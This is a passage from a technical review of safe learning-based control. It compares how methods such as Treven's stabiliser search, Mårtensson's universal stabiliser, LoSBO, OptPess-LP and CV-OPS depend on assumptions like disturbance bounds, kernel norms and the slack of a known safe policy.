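Goel and colleagues call a stabilising controller coarse-grained information about the system, because knowing A and B to some fixed accuracy is enough to compute one. The bottom two rows of the table show how valuable that rough knowledge is.

### Finding a stabilising controller from one run

A learner doesn't need an accurate model to stabilise a system. In the running example, once the learner has narrowed a to an interval less than 2 wide, a single feedback rule keeps the state bounded for every a in that interval. Treven and colleagues use this fact to end the dangerous phase as early as possible.

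Treven and colleagues' algorithm applies random inputs and updates its estimate of A and B after each step. It surrounds the estimate with an ellipsoid that contains the true system with probability 1 − δ, and uses semidefinite programming to look for one controller that stabilises every system in the ellipsoid. If it finds one, it stops exploring and returns that controller. Otherwise it takes another step. They derive two versions of this test from different branches of control theory and prove that whenever one finds a controller, so does the other.

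They also prove that, with normally distributed probes, the search ends in finite time. The search is shorter for systems that some controller can stabilise with small gains and a wide margin. The designer doesn't have to set the length of the experiment in advance, whereas an earlier method required a length based on unknown system parameters.

The proof assumes that the entries of A and B are drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, whose spread the designer knows. This assumption replaces the stabilising controller. It also lets the algorithm check its ellipsoid after every step without widening it to allow for repeated checks, because if the prior distribution is right, the probability calculated from the data is correct whenever the algorithm stops. If the prior is wrong, the stated probability may be wrong too.

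During the search, the state grows exponentially, which Treven and colleagues acknowledge can be highly problematic. They therefore also tried probes designed using the current estimates. In experiments, these shortened the search and substantially reduced its cost. The proof that the search always ends does not cover these probes, but any controller the algorithm returns still stabilises the system with the stated probability.

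### Bounded noise and full control

*Robust Model-Free Learning and Control without Prior Knowledge* (Ho and Doyle, 2020) assumes neither a prior distribution nor a bound on the dynamics. The disturbances and measurement noise must be bounded, but the designer doesn't have to know the bound. The method also requires an input that acts directly on every state variable. Many machines don't meet this condition. A car's pedals, for example, affect its position only by changing its speed.

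The controller writes the current state as a weighted combination of earlier states, choosing the weights with the smallest total size. It then applies the same weights to what it learned from those earlier steps to get an input that should cancel the dynamics.

In the running example, suppose the state is 0.5 and the controller has no data, so it applies no input. With a = 1.6 and a disturbance of 0.05, the next state is 0.85. This is 1.7 times the earlier state, so the controller estimates a as 1.7 and applies −1.7 × 0.85 = −1.445. The ideal input would be −1.6 × 0.85 = −1.36. The error of 0.085 is the old disturbance multiplied by the weight of 1.7, and the next state is −0.085 plus a new disturbance.

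Small weights keep old disturbances from growing. If the state jumps to a much larger value, the controller has to use large weights and may make a large error. However, the jump also provides data that help it handle similar states in future. Ho and Doyle prove that only finitely many such jumps can occur, after which the state converges to a bounded region.

How far the state may go before then depends on the unknown dynamics and disturbances, so the designer can't calculate it in advance. If a were 5 in the example, the first step would take the state to 2.55. The hard systems in Chen and Hazan's lower bound also have an input for every variable, so the bound applies to this controller. The controller will eventually stabilise those systems, but only after the state has become extremely large.

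### Universal stabilisers

In the 1980s, control theorists asked how little information about a system a controller needs to stabilise it. Adaptive controllers had usually required the system's order (the number of variables in its state), the direction in which the input pushes, and other structural information. By 1984, several researchers had shown that some of these requirements were unnecessary.

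Mårtensson (1985), in *Adaptive Stabilization of General, Multivariable, Continuous- or Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, reduced what the designer must know to a single number, l. Some linear controller with l memory variables must be able to stabilise the system, but the designer doesn't need to know which one. For continuous-time systems, other researchers had shown that this information is also necessary for a controller of fixed structure. If l is unknown, the controller can search over its possible values as well.

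The method searches through all possible controllers. The controller's settings move along a curve that passes arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and they advance according to the accumulated size of the system's outputs and the controller's inputs. The search continues as long as these signals persist. When the settings come close enough to a combination that works, the signals shrink towards zero and the search stops. Mårtensson proved that the state then converges to zero. *Correction and simplification* (1993) later revised the proof.

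Mårtensson called the controller absolutely useless for every practical purpose and valued it only as proof that such a controller can exist. Fu and Barmish (1986) showed why it is impractical in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*. When they simulated a controller of this type on a one-variable system starting from a value of 1, the output peaked at 300,000.

This result doesn't contradict Mårtensson's theorem, which guarantees only that the state stays bounded and eventually converges. Like any stability guarantee, it doesn't ensure that the state stays within a given safety limit. If the limit had been 10, the simulated system would have exceeded it 30,000-fold before converging. Even starting very close to zero can lead to a large excursion.

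Fu and Barmish fixed this by asking for more knowledge. They assume an upper limit on the order of the system and a closed, bounded set that contains all its possible parameters. A finite list of controllers is then enough to cover the whole set. Their method tries each controller in turn and moves on if the output doesn't shrink quickly enough. They prove that

‖x(t)‖² ≤ M·e^(−λt)·‖x(0)‖²,

where ‖x‖ is the distance from zero, including the controller's own memory variables, and the positive constants M and λ are the same for every system in the set.

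This makes it possible to respect a safety limit if there are no disturbances. If M were 10,000, the state could never grow beyond 100 times its initial size, so a state that started within 0.01 of zero would stay within a limit of 1. But M is a product with one factor for each controller on the list, so it can be very large. The designer has in effect replaced a baseline controller with a list of candidates, knowing that one of them works but not which.

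### Experimenting when no input is certified

Recent work looks for weaker substitutes for a baseline that still let the controller respect a safety limit. One approach uses a safety filter that accepts an input only if a control barrier function h can't fall too fast under any plausible model. If the model is poor, every input may fail this test, and most filters would then need a backup controller. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) have the controller run an experiment instead.

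They use a Gaussian process to calculate a confidence interval for how fast h will change under each input. If the lower end of the interval is acceptable for at least one input, the filter applies the acceptable input closest to the one the main controller proposed. If no input passes, it applies the input whose interval has the highest upper end, which would be safest under the most favourable plausible model. It then measures the result, updates the model and repeats the test.

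The proof requires that in every state some input satisfies the safety condition by at least a margin ε. Since the upper ends of the intervals are at or above the true values, the upper end for the input the filter tries must be at least ε. The filter requires a margin of ε/2 at the lower end, so if the input fails the test, its interval must be at least ε/2 wide. Each experiment therefore happens where the model is still quite uncertain, which can occur only a limited number of times. If the controller samples fast enough, it will finish these experiments before the system can reach the edge of the safe set.

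For example, suppose a cart is half a metre from a wall. Its motor can move it at up to 1 m/s, but it is not known which command moves it in which direction. An experiment lasting 0.01 seconds moves the cart at most 1 cm, so there is room for dozens of such experiments to find out which command moves the cart away from the wall.

Capone and colleagues prove that the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer must know the barrier function, its margin, and limits on how fast the state can change and how complicated the dynamics are relative to the kernel. The system must also start well inside the safe set. Unlike a designer with a baseline controller, who knows which input is safe in each state, the designer here knows only that one exists. Even that takes some physical knowledge, such as whether a car's brakes are strong enough to maintain a given distance from the car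 in front.

In simulations of one car following another and of a quadrotor, the controller had no model of how its inputs affected the system. It stayed safe in the runs shown in detail, and learned enough to stop exploring after about six seconds with the car and two with the quadrotor. However, it sampled 100,000 times per second. At lower rates it sometimes failed, although less often than a controller that tried random inputs.

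### Learning the backup policy

Another approach keeps the backup policy but has the learner find it. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies at the same time, one to collect reward and a backup to minimise the chance of ever violating a safety rule. Before the first policy takes an action, the method estimates the risk of taking that action and then following the backup policy. If the estimate exceeds the allowance for that step, the backup policy acts instead. The allowances add up to at most ε, the permitted risk for the whole run.

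The guarantee depends on what the learner knows. If it knows the probability of every transition, it can compute the backup policy before training and stay within the permitted risk from the first episode. Otherwise it has to estimate either the transition probabilities or the risk itself from experience.

When the learner estimates the transition probabilities, the theorem requires it to have tried every action in every state a number of times proportional to

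(H/ε′)²·|S|·log(|A|·|S|/δ),

where H is the number of steps within which danger becomes apparent, ε′ is the permitted error in the risk estimate, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.01, 100 states, four actions and δ = 5%, this comes to about 900 million tries of each action in each state, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The tries include the very actions that the method is supposed to prevent.

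The main theorem also assumes that the backup policy is already safe enough in every starting state. RECREG therefore can't guarantee safety while that policy is still poor, although it removes the need to design one by hand. In tests on small simulated environments, RECREG met the required safety level in almost all cases. Those results are averages over the last 100 training episodes, so they measure safety after most of the learning was over.

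### Abstaining instead of acting

Some learners can decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study this option for problems in which a single mistake can be arbitrarily harmful. They start with the Heaven or Hell problem, a thought experiment in which one of two actions is unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad. The learner can only guess which is which, so any useful guarantee has to assume some prior knowledge.

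In their model, the learner sees an input x in each round and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to an existing policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to work for the most familiar input, which they place at the origin, and distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, where L is now a Lipschitz constant.

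A learner in this model must be cautious. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough for their average distance from the origin to be infinite, a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But caution isn't always enough. Suppose there are T rounds and every input lies at distance T. Given what the learner knows about the origin, committing might always earn 1, or it might earn 1 − L·T. Committing once could lose about L·T, while never committing could forgo a total reward of T, so no learner can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero.

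Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains whenever an input is more than about ln T from the origin. It divides the region inside this radius into small cubes and commits in each one until the data show that committing there is harmful. Over a million rounds, the radius is about 13.8. With L = 1, no commitment can lose more than about 14, so the learner can recover from its mistakes.

When inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the average regret per round goes to zero. With n-dimensional inputs, one part of the total regret over T rounds grows roughly like T^((n+1)/(n+2)), which is T^(2/3) for one dimension and T^(11/12) for ten. The other part is T times the probability that an input falls outside the radius, because abstaining there may forgo rewards.

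Abstention serves as the baseline here, and the learner knows from the start that abstaining is safe. Other methods with a safe fallback usually assume that each violation is bounded and that the fallback satisfies the constraint by a known margin. Liaw and Plaut replace these assumptions with the limit on how quickly rewards can change. The designer must also know L, the noise level and a familiar input where the existing policy works.

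The model has no dynamics, so the learner's choices don't affect the inputs it sees later. This fits a medical diagnosis program fairly well if a doctor can take over when the program declines to make a diagnosis. It doesn't fit an unstable aircraft, because doing nothing is also a control input, and the state keeps growing while the controller abstains.

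## What each guarantee depends on and how it can fail

Guaranteed safety is a stronger claim than high-probability safety when both rest on the same assumptions, but they rarely rest on the same ones. Suppose one engineer proves that a machine will never break its limits, using a disturbance bound with a 5% chance of being wrong. Another proves that a similar machine is safe with probability 99%, using assumptions with a 1% chance of being wrong. The first machine could fail with probability up to 5%, while the second could fail with probability up to about 2%.

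The table shows what the usual proofs of each kind assume.

| Subject of the assumption | Guaranteed safety | High-probability safety with a Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances | They never exceed a stated size | Large ones become rare at a known rate |
| Unknown dynamics | They lie in the initial uncertainty set | Their norm, which measures how complicated they are, is below a known limit |
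| Learning from data | The controller discards only models that no allowed disturbance could explain | The controller uses confidence intervals as wide as the theorem requires |

Both kinds of proof also assume that these conditions still hold after the machine goes into service. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, points out that constraints chosen during design can become unsafe or too cautious when, for example, traffic gets denser or other drivers become more aggressive. The proposed method forecasts such changes and adjusts the constraints in advance. It substantially reduced collisions in simulated driving, but it assumes that the changes follow a predictable pattern.

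### When the disturbance bound is wrong

In the running example, the designer assumes that disturbances never exceed 0.1. Suppose a = 1.6 and the state is at the edge of the safe set, x = 1. The baseline u = −1.2x brings the next state to 0.4 plus the disturbance. A disturbance of 0.6, six times the assumed bound, would put the state back at the edge, and a larger one would push it out of the safe set.

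The baseline can tolerate such a large error because it leaves most of the safe set unused. Exploration uses up that margin, and with a full probe of 0.5, any disturbance above 0.1 can violate the limit. A wrong bound is therefore most dangerous when the controller explores as far as its model allows.

A wrong disturbance bound can also give the learner a wrong estimate without any visible sign. Suppose a = 1.6, the state is 0.5, and a disturbance of −0.3 arrives. Under the baseline, the next state is −0.1, which is safe. But the controller is designed to assume disturbances of at most 0.1 in size, so it calculates that a lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Under that estimate, the rule u = −x would bring any safe state within 0.3 of zero, so the controller switches to that rule and allows probes of up to 0.7. From x = 1, a probe of 0.7 takes the real state to 1.3 even with no disturbance.

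Defenders of hard bounds reply that engineers can choose generous bounds and check them against the data. In this example, a second measurement at x = 0.5 with no disturbance would put a between 1.4 and 1.8. No value of a fits both measurements, so one of the controller's assumptions must be false. The controller could then return to the original baseline, which is safe for the whole original range. This works only if the contradiction appears before the dangerous probe. Data that fit the bound also don't prove that it is correct, since the largest disturbance may not have happened yet.

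Generous bounds also limit exploration. If the designer allows for disturbances of up to 0.5, the largest safe probe from the edge shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. In harder problems, there may be no safe controller left. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (Lavaei, 2025) describes a simulated spacecraft with three state variables, each subject to disturbances of up to 0.15. A robust method that used only this bound found no controller. When Lavaei also assumed that the disturbances were uniformly distributed, a stochastic method found one that stays safe for 20 steps with at least 93% probability. Lavaei accepts that the robust method is preferable when it finds a controller, because it adds no risk.

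### When the noise distribution is wrong

Lavaei's method needs only upper limits on the mean and covariance of the disturbances. Engineers can estimate these limits by repeating an experiment from the same starting state with the same inputs, which the method assumes they can do safely.

Suppose the disturbances are independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Under the baseline controller, the expected value of x² at the next step is at most 0.16x² + 0.01. If the system starts at zero, the theorem Lavaei uses shows that the risk of reaching the safety limit within T steps is at most 1 − 0.99^T. This bound is 18% for 20 steps and 63% for 100.

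If the disturbances are normally distributed, the real risk over 100 steps is below one in 10^17. But if only the standard deviation is known, almost no bound lower than 63% can be guaranteed. For example, a disturbance could be zero except for a 0.98% chance at each step of a jump of 1.01 in either direction. It would have the same standard deviation and about a 63% chance of breaking the limit within 100 steps. An engineer who took 100 measurements beforehand would have a 37% chance of seeing no jump. The low risk in the normal case therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption about rare events.

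Assuming less about the noise also makes learning slower. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, derive confidence intervals for several types of noise. Each interval has one part for the places where data are missing and another for the noise. If the interval has to hold at 100 grid points, at one fixed time, with 99% probability, their formulas multiply the noise part by 4.6 when the noise is sub-Gaussian and by 141 when the designer knows only its variance. These figures leave out a correction for the gaps between the grid points.

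### Why Gaussian noise rules out permanent safety

Under independent, normally distributed disturbances, every system eventually leaves a bounded safe set. In the running example, the controller can choose the average next state, but the disturbance then moves it. The safest choice is the centre of the safe set, where only a disturbance larger than 1 causes a violation. If the standard deviation is 0.3, this happens with a probability of about 0.086% at every step, even if the controller knows a exactly. The chance of staying safe for T steps is therefore at most 0.99914^T, which goes to zero as T grows. Over 1,000 steps, the risk of a violation is at least 58%.

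The unavoidable risk depends on the size of the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is about 1.5 × 10^−23 per step, so the machine would wear out long before the accumulated risk became significant.

Instead of a maximum disturbance, a proof of safety for unlimited time can assume that noise shrinks to zero as the state approaches zero, as Lavaei does. Suppose each disturbance in the running example is the state multiplied by a random number with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The expected value of x² then falls at every step, and a system that starts at 0.1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching the limit. A motor whose errors are proportional to its commands might behave like this, but gusts of wind don't, because they are just as strong when the aircraft is flying level.

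### The smoothness constant

A controller that uses a Gaussian process needs B, an upper bound on the norm of the unknown function, to compute its confidence intervals. The norm is large when the function changes a lot between points that the kernel treats as similar. For example, if a function equals 1 at one point and −1 at another, its norm must be at least about 1.5 when the kernel value between the points is 0.1, and at least about 4.5 when it is 0.9.

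Measurements can show that the function's RKHS norm is large but not that it is small, because the function may vary in complicated ways between the measured points. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) explains that finite data in general provide only an underestimate.

Engineers also cannot easily work out the norm from what they know about a machine. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) review the known mathematical descriptions of the norm in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. For many kernels, it resembles an energy that penalises rapid variation, which helps intuition, but they found no realistic case in which anyone had turned ordinary engineering knowledge into a number for B.

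They also found that every implementation they knew of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretical interval with a rule of thumb, such as two, three or four times the Gaussian process's uncertainty. To see whether this matters, they generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function. The versions that used the theoretical interval were supposed to have at most a 1% risk of an unsafe experiment.

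| How the algorithm decided what was safe | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb (twice the uncertainty) | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Theory with B = 2.5, too low | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Theory with B = 10, correct | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| Theory with B = 20, too high | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |
| Lipschitz constant and noise bound | 0% | 0% | 0.018% |

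The theorem guarantees a risk of at most 1% for every function, so an average that looks acceptable at B = 2.5 isn't enough for a designer, who has only one function to deal with. A very large B isn't a good solution either, because the algorithm then often can't certify any new experiment. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms can't at present ensure safety in practice as long as they depend on B.

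Their alternative, LoSBO (the last row of the table), requires a Lipschitz constant L and a maximum noise E. After measuring a value y at one point, it accepts another point at distance d as safe if y − E − L·d is at least the safety threshold. This is SafeOpt's rule with y − E in place of the lower confidence bound. If L and E are correct, every point it accepts is certain to be safe. The Gaussian process only helps choose which safe point to try next, so a poor statistical model can slow the search without making it unsafe.

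LoSBO thus makes a high-probability method safer by assuming a maximum slope and a maximum noise level, the kind of assumption that guaranteed safety uses. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can judge both from physics or detailed simulations. They have not proved that LoSBO always explores enough, although it did well in their experiments.

### Estimating the constant from data

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues object that the Lipschitz constant is usually unknown too, and about as hard to estimate as the norm. In their example, the task is to tune the number a in x(t+1) = a·x(t). The state returns to zero at a = 0.9999 but grows exponentially at a = 1.0001. Performance therefore changes very steeply near the edge of the safe region, where a safe learner most needs a reliable limit on the slope.

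One algorithm estimates the norm during the search. After each experiment, it generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data and sets the bound B near the top of the range of their norms. As data accumulate, the random functions become more like the true one and the estimate gets tighter. B was too low for two of 200 test functions. The algorithm also tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment.

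The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the algorithm's random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is prior knowledge about the true function. The test also favoured this assumption, because its 200 functions were random combinations of kernel functions, much like those the algorithm generates.

Wenzel and colleagues avoid the random functions by studying how the estimated norm grows as the measurements get closer together. Suppose the squared norm of the simplest function through the data is 12, then 14, then 15, as the spacing halves each time. The increases also halve, so the sequence approaches 16, which gives a norm of 4. For many common kernels, they prove that the remaining error shrinks at a steady rate of this kind if the function is slightly smoother than the kernel requires. But their method needs measurements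 without noise, at points that are all safe to visit. It therefore suits a function that a computer can evaluate offline, such as the output of a slow predictive controller, but not a machine whose safe region is still unknown.

*Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) describes finding a reliable limit that isn't too cautious as an open problem. It mentions the practical approach of multiplying the norm of the estimated function by a safety factor. A factor of 2 is enough only if the estimated norm is at least half of the true norm.

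In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the limit B applies only to the difference between the true dynamics and a model the designer supplies. An accurate physical model therefore justifies a lower B, but someone still has to specify how accurate the model is.

### Guarantees that sound alike

A stated probability can refer to a single step or a whole run. Other guarantees sound similar but cover something else.

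Some guarantees limit only the long-run average of errors. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) studies a safety filter that relies on a neural network's estimate of how safe each action is. The filter subtracts a margin from the estimate and switches to a backup policy if the result is too low. After each step, it compares its prediction with an updated estimate based on the new observation. If the prediction overstated safety by more than the margin, the filter counts an error and becomes more cautious. Otherwise, it becomes slightly less cautious.

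If the designer chooses an error rate of 5%, the average rate will be at most 5% in the long run. With typical settings (a starting rate of 5% and an adjustment speed of 0.05), the theorem allows up to 25 errors in the first 100 steps and 70 in the first 1,000. The result needs no disturbance bound, noise distribution or smoothness constant, and it holds even if conditions change. But any one of those errors could be a crash. The errors also concern the network's own safety estimate, which may be wrong about the real system, and nobody has certified the backup policy. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. In simulations, their filter led to fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold.

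Other guarantees attach a confidence level to a probability of safety. Lavaei proves with at least 96% confidence that the spacecraft controller is safe for 20 steps with a probability of at least 93%. The 7% risk comes from disturbances to the spacecraft. The other 4% is the chance that the data were unrepresentative, in which case the guarantee doesn't limit the risk. More data would reduce the 4% but not the 7%. Together they allow about an 11% chance of a violation. Tokmak and colleagues' result has the same form and gives 99% confidence in an 89% probability of safety with the settings in their experiments.

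Calling a learned certificate "verified" can also mean different things. Wang and colleagues define a safety certificate as a function that describes a safe set in which some control can always keep the system. For a barrier function, a suitable input must exist at every point on the edge of the set. A neural network trained to meet this condition may still violate it at some points.

An engineer can check by testing randomly chosen states. If 3,000 all pass, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of all states would fail. This is weak evidence of safety, because a controller doesn't visit states at random and may spend much of its time in those that would fail.

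Worst-case verification covers every state. Suppose the quantity that must stay positive changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. On a grid with points 0.01 apart, no state is more than 0.005 from a grid point, so a value above 0.01 at every grid point proves that the quantity is positive everywhere. This takes 201 points in the running example, but the same spacing with five state variables would take more than 300 billion.

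Even then, the proof applies only to the dynamics used in the check. A learning controller would have to repeat the check for every model in its uncertainty set. If that set is a confidence set, the system is guaranteed safe only with probability 1 − δ, however rigorous the verification was.

### Does stating the risk make it more honest?

Supporters of high-probability safety argue that a hard bound also carries risk, and that stating the risk lets a regulator or owner decide whether to accept it.

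A counterargument is that δ covers only the risks inside the statistical model. When Fiedler and colleagues set B, the assumed bound on the function's norm, too low, the stated risk was 1% but the actual risk for one function was 13%. Such an error may be harder to notice behind a precise risk figure than in an explicit bound, because an engineer can check an assumed maximum gust against weather records but has no similar records for a norm.

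Whether to assume a hard bound or a probability distribution depends on what is known about the uncertainty. An engineer who knows that a motor can't produce more than a certain force has good reason to use a hard bound. A distribution may be easier to defend for sensor noise with years of records.

### Combining a hard bound with a statistical model

Many recent methods use both kinds of assumption. Prajapat and colleagues, for example, assume a maximum disturbance and model the dynamics with a Gaussian process, so δ covers only the risk that the model is wrong. They divide δ among the state variables, so with six variables and δ = 6%, each is allowed a 1% chance of error.

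In such a method, the disturbance bound also implies that zero-mean noise is sub-Gaussian. If the noise never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude, its sub-Gaussian constant is at most 0.1, so the designer doesn't have to justify a separate assumption about its tails.

This combination can give a more precise estimate than a hard bound alone. With the loose bound from the earlier example (0.1, when real disturbances never exceed 0.05), set-membership estimation at a state of 0.5 can never narrow the estimate of a below ±0.1. Averaging 100 measurements planned in advance narrows it to within ±0.065 with 99% confidence, and more measurements would narrow it further. The controller can still plan for disturbances of up to 0.1 at every step.

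The added assumption is that the disturbances average zero. If a constant disturbance of 0.05 acts on the system, every measurement of *a* is too high by 0.1, and the interval of ±0.065 misses the true value. The set-membership estimate would still include it. The controller would not detect the error, because the disturbance is well within the bound and the measurements agree with each other.

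## What a known safe policy buys in reinforcement learning

In an unstable linear system, starting without a stabilising controller can make learning exponentially harder. Reinforcement learning researchers have measured how much a known safe policy helps in an easier setting, where the learner restarts after each short episode. Most of their results concern the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. Each episode lasts H steps, and every step earns a reward and incurs a safety cost, both between 0 and 1 on average. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most τ.

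Suppose a delivery robot makes five-step trips through a building with five locations, with two possible actions at each. The safety cost of a step is 1 if the robot blocks someone's way and 0 otherwise, and the limit is an average of one blockage per trip, so τ = 1. A cautious policy that blocks someone on 10% of steps has an expected cost of 0.5 per trip, so it is strictly safe, with a slack of 0.5.

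By 2021, several algorithms could learn in an unknown CMDP with regret of order √K over K episodes. Their total violation of the cost limit could also grow like √K, so a robot that ran longer could break the limit by more in total.

### Exploring from a strictly safe policy

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents OptPess-LP, an algorithm that eliminates these violations when the learner knows a strictly safe policy π⁰ and its expected cost c⁰. The algorithm uses optimistic estimates of rewards and pessimistic estimates of costs.

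After trying an action N times in a given state, the algorithm allows for an error of β = √(Z/N) in each estimate, where Z = ln(16|S|²|A|HK/δ). It adds a multiple of β to the estimated reward and (1 + H|S|)·β to the estimated cost. The 1 covers the error in the cost itself. The H|S| term covers errors in the transition probabilities, since each of the |S| probabilities could be wrong by β, and arriving in a different state could change the later cost by up to H.

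Before each episode, OptPess-LP computes the pessimistic cost of π⁰. If this cost is at least halfway from c⁰ to τ, the estimates are still too rough and the algorithm runs π⁰ again. Otherwise, it uses a linear programme to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most τ, and runs that policy.

The safety proof is short. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the error allowances are large enough, so no policy's true cost exceeds its pessimistic cost. Every policy the algorithm runs is therefore either π⁰, which is safe by assumption, or a policy whose true cost is at most τ. With the same probability, the regret is at most

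Õ( H³·√(|S|³|A|K) / (τ − c⁰) + H⁵|S|³|A| / min{(τ − c⁰)², τ − c⁰} ).

The first term grows with the number of episodes, while the second depends on that number only through logarithmic factors. Part of the second term accounts for the episodes in which the algorithm has to run π⁰.

That opening phase can be very long. Suppose the robot plans for 100 million trips with δ = 5%, and the cautious policy always takes the same route. Its pessimistic cost after N trips is then about 0.5 + 130·√(29.7/N), which must fall below 0.75 before the phase can end. This takes about 8 million trips, or 15 years at one trip a minute, in a building with only five locations. An engineer could use smaller error allowances, as users of Gaussian processes often do, but the proof would then no longer apply.

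### Why slack matters

The slack of the known policy, τ − c⁰, appears in both terms of the regret bound. Halving the slack doubles the first term and, if the slack is below 1, quadruples the second.

The second effect is easier to see in the example. If the cautious policy had a cost of 0.75, its pessimistic cost would have to come within 0.125 of the true cost instead of 0.25. Twice the precision takes four times as much data, so the opening phase would last about 32 million trips.

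The first effect arises because the best policy may use up the whole limit. Suppose the limit and the policy's true cost are both 1, and the remaining uncertainty adds 0.01, so the algorithm can't yet confirm that the policy is safe. The learner could make room by choosing the cautious policy at random for some trips. If the cautious policy has a cost of 0.5, about 2% of trips are enough to bring the pessimistic average down to 1. If its cost is 0.75, the learner needs about 4% and gives up about twice as much reward. The proof by Liu and colleagues uses such a mixture as a benchmark for OptPess-LP.

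A better algorithm couldn't avoid this dependence on slack. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) constructs two problems, each with a single state and one constraint. If an algorithm's total violation over T episodes grows more slowly than √T in the first problem, its regret in the second must be at least of order √T/ρ with substantial probability, where ρ is the largest slack of any policy. The leading term in OptPess-LP's regret bound depends on slack in the same way.

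Slack leaves room for experiments, as the unused part of the safe set left room for probing in the one-variable example. A baseline that only just meets its limit is safe but has no slack to experiment with.

### When a safe policy exists but nobody knows it

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, requires the designer to know that a strictly safe policy exists and what its expected cost is, but it doesn't need the policy itself to start from.

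In each episode, the algorithm runs the policy that maximises estimated reward minus a weight times estimated safety cost. If the estimated cost plus a margin exceeds the limit, the weight increases for the next episode. Otherwise it decreases, but never below zero. The margin shrinks roughly like 1/√k, where k is the episode number. Unlike OptPess-LP, the algorithm underestimates costs by design, so it may run unsafe policies early on. It is also faster to compute, because dynamic programming replaces the linear programme.

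OptPess-PrimalDual has regret of the same order as OptPess-LP, and with high probability its total constraint violation stays below a constant, regardless of the number of episodes K. This bound holds because the errors in the cost estimates and the safety margins both add up to order √K, so the margins cancel the errors.

The constant can be very large. The proof relies on the margin only after the margin has fallen to half the slack, which takes about 2 billion trips in the robot example. Until then, the theorem allows a violation on every trip.

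Liu and colleagues also add up violations generously. They sum the amount by which each episode's expected cost exceeds the limit, and count episodes below the limit as negative. A robot whose expected cost was 1 above the limit in 100 episodes and 0.1 below it in the next 1,000 would have a total violation of zero. Stradi and colleagues object that avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash.

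They therefore count only the episodes above the limit, and still obtain a constant total with an algorithm called CV-OPS. The algorithm first searches for a strictly safe policy. One learning routine chooses policies to reduce the violation, while a second puts the weight on the constraint that the first violates most. The search ends when the average cost is clearly below every limit. A random choice among all the policies tried so far then serves as the known safe policy. The bound on the length of the search is proportional to 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the slack, so halving the slack multiplies the bound by 16.

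A constant total is a much milder penalty than the exponential one for linear systems, but a mistake can also do less harm in a CMDP with episodes. The cost of a step is at most 1 on average, and the system returns to its starting conditions after H steps, so no mistake can make the next episode harder. For a machine that can break, this assumption rules out much of the harm that a baseline controller would otherwise have to prevent.

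### Is a known baseline too much to ask?

A sceptic could say that these theorems assume most of what the learner is meant to find out. Someone must already have measured or calculated how the policy behaves in a system whose dynamics are supposedly unknown in order to know π⁰ and c⁰.

The objection applies less to knowing the cost c⁰ than to knowing the policy π⁰. Liu and colleagues show that a learner who knows π⁰ but not c⁰ can estimate c⁰ by running π⁰ repeatedly, which is safe by assumption. The learner stops when the gap between the measured cost and the limit is three times the possible error. With high probability, the upper estimate of c⁰ then leaves at least half of the true gap, so OptPess-LP still has zero violation and regret of the same order as when c⁰ is known.

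*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu et al., 2026) uses a similar stopping rule for problems with several competing goals, such as speed and energy use. For the robot, this rule would take about 10,000 trips to measure a slack of 0.5, a small addition to the 8 million that OptPess-LP then needs.

The safe policy itself is harder to do without. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Bernasconi and colleagues showing that, without further assumptions, no learner can both keep every choice within the limit with high probability and have regret that grows more slowly than time. This holds even with a single state, because the learner starts with no evidence that any choice is safe.

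The table compares four levels of prior knowledge. Each result holds with high probability, and the regret is of order √K in every row.

| What the learner knows about the constraints | Total violation of the expected-cost limit |
|---|---|
| A strictly safe policy and its cost | None |
| A strictly safe policy but not its cost | None |
| Only that a strictly safe policy exists | At most a constant |
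| Only that some policy meets the limit | Of order √K |

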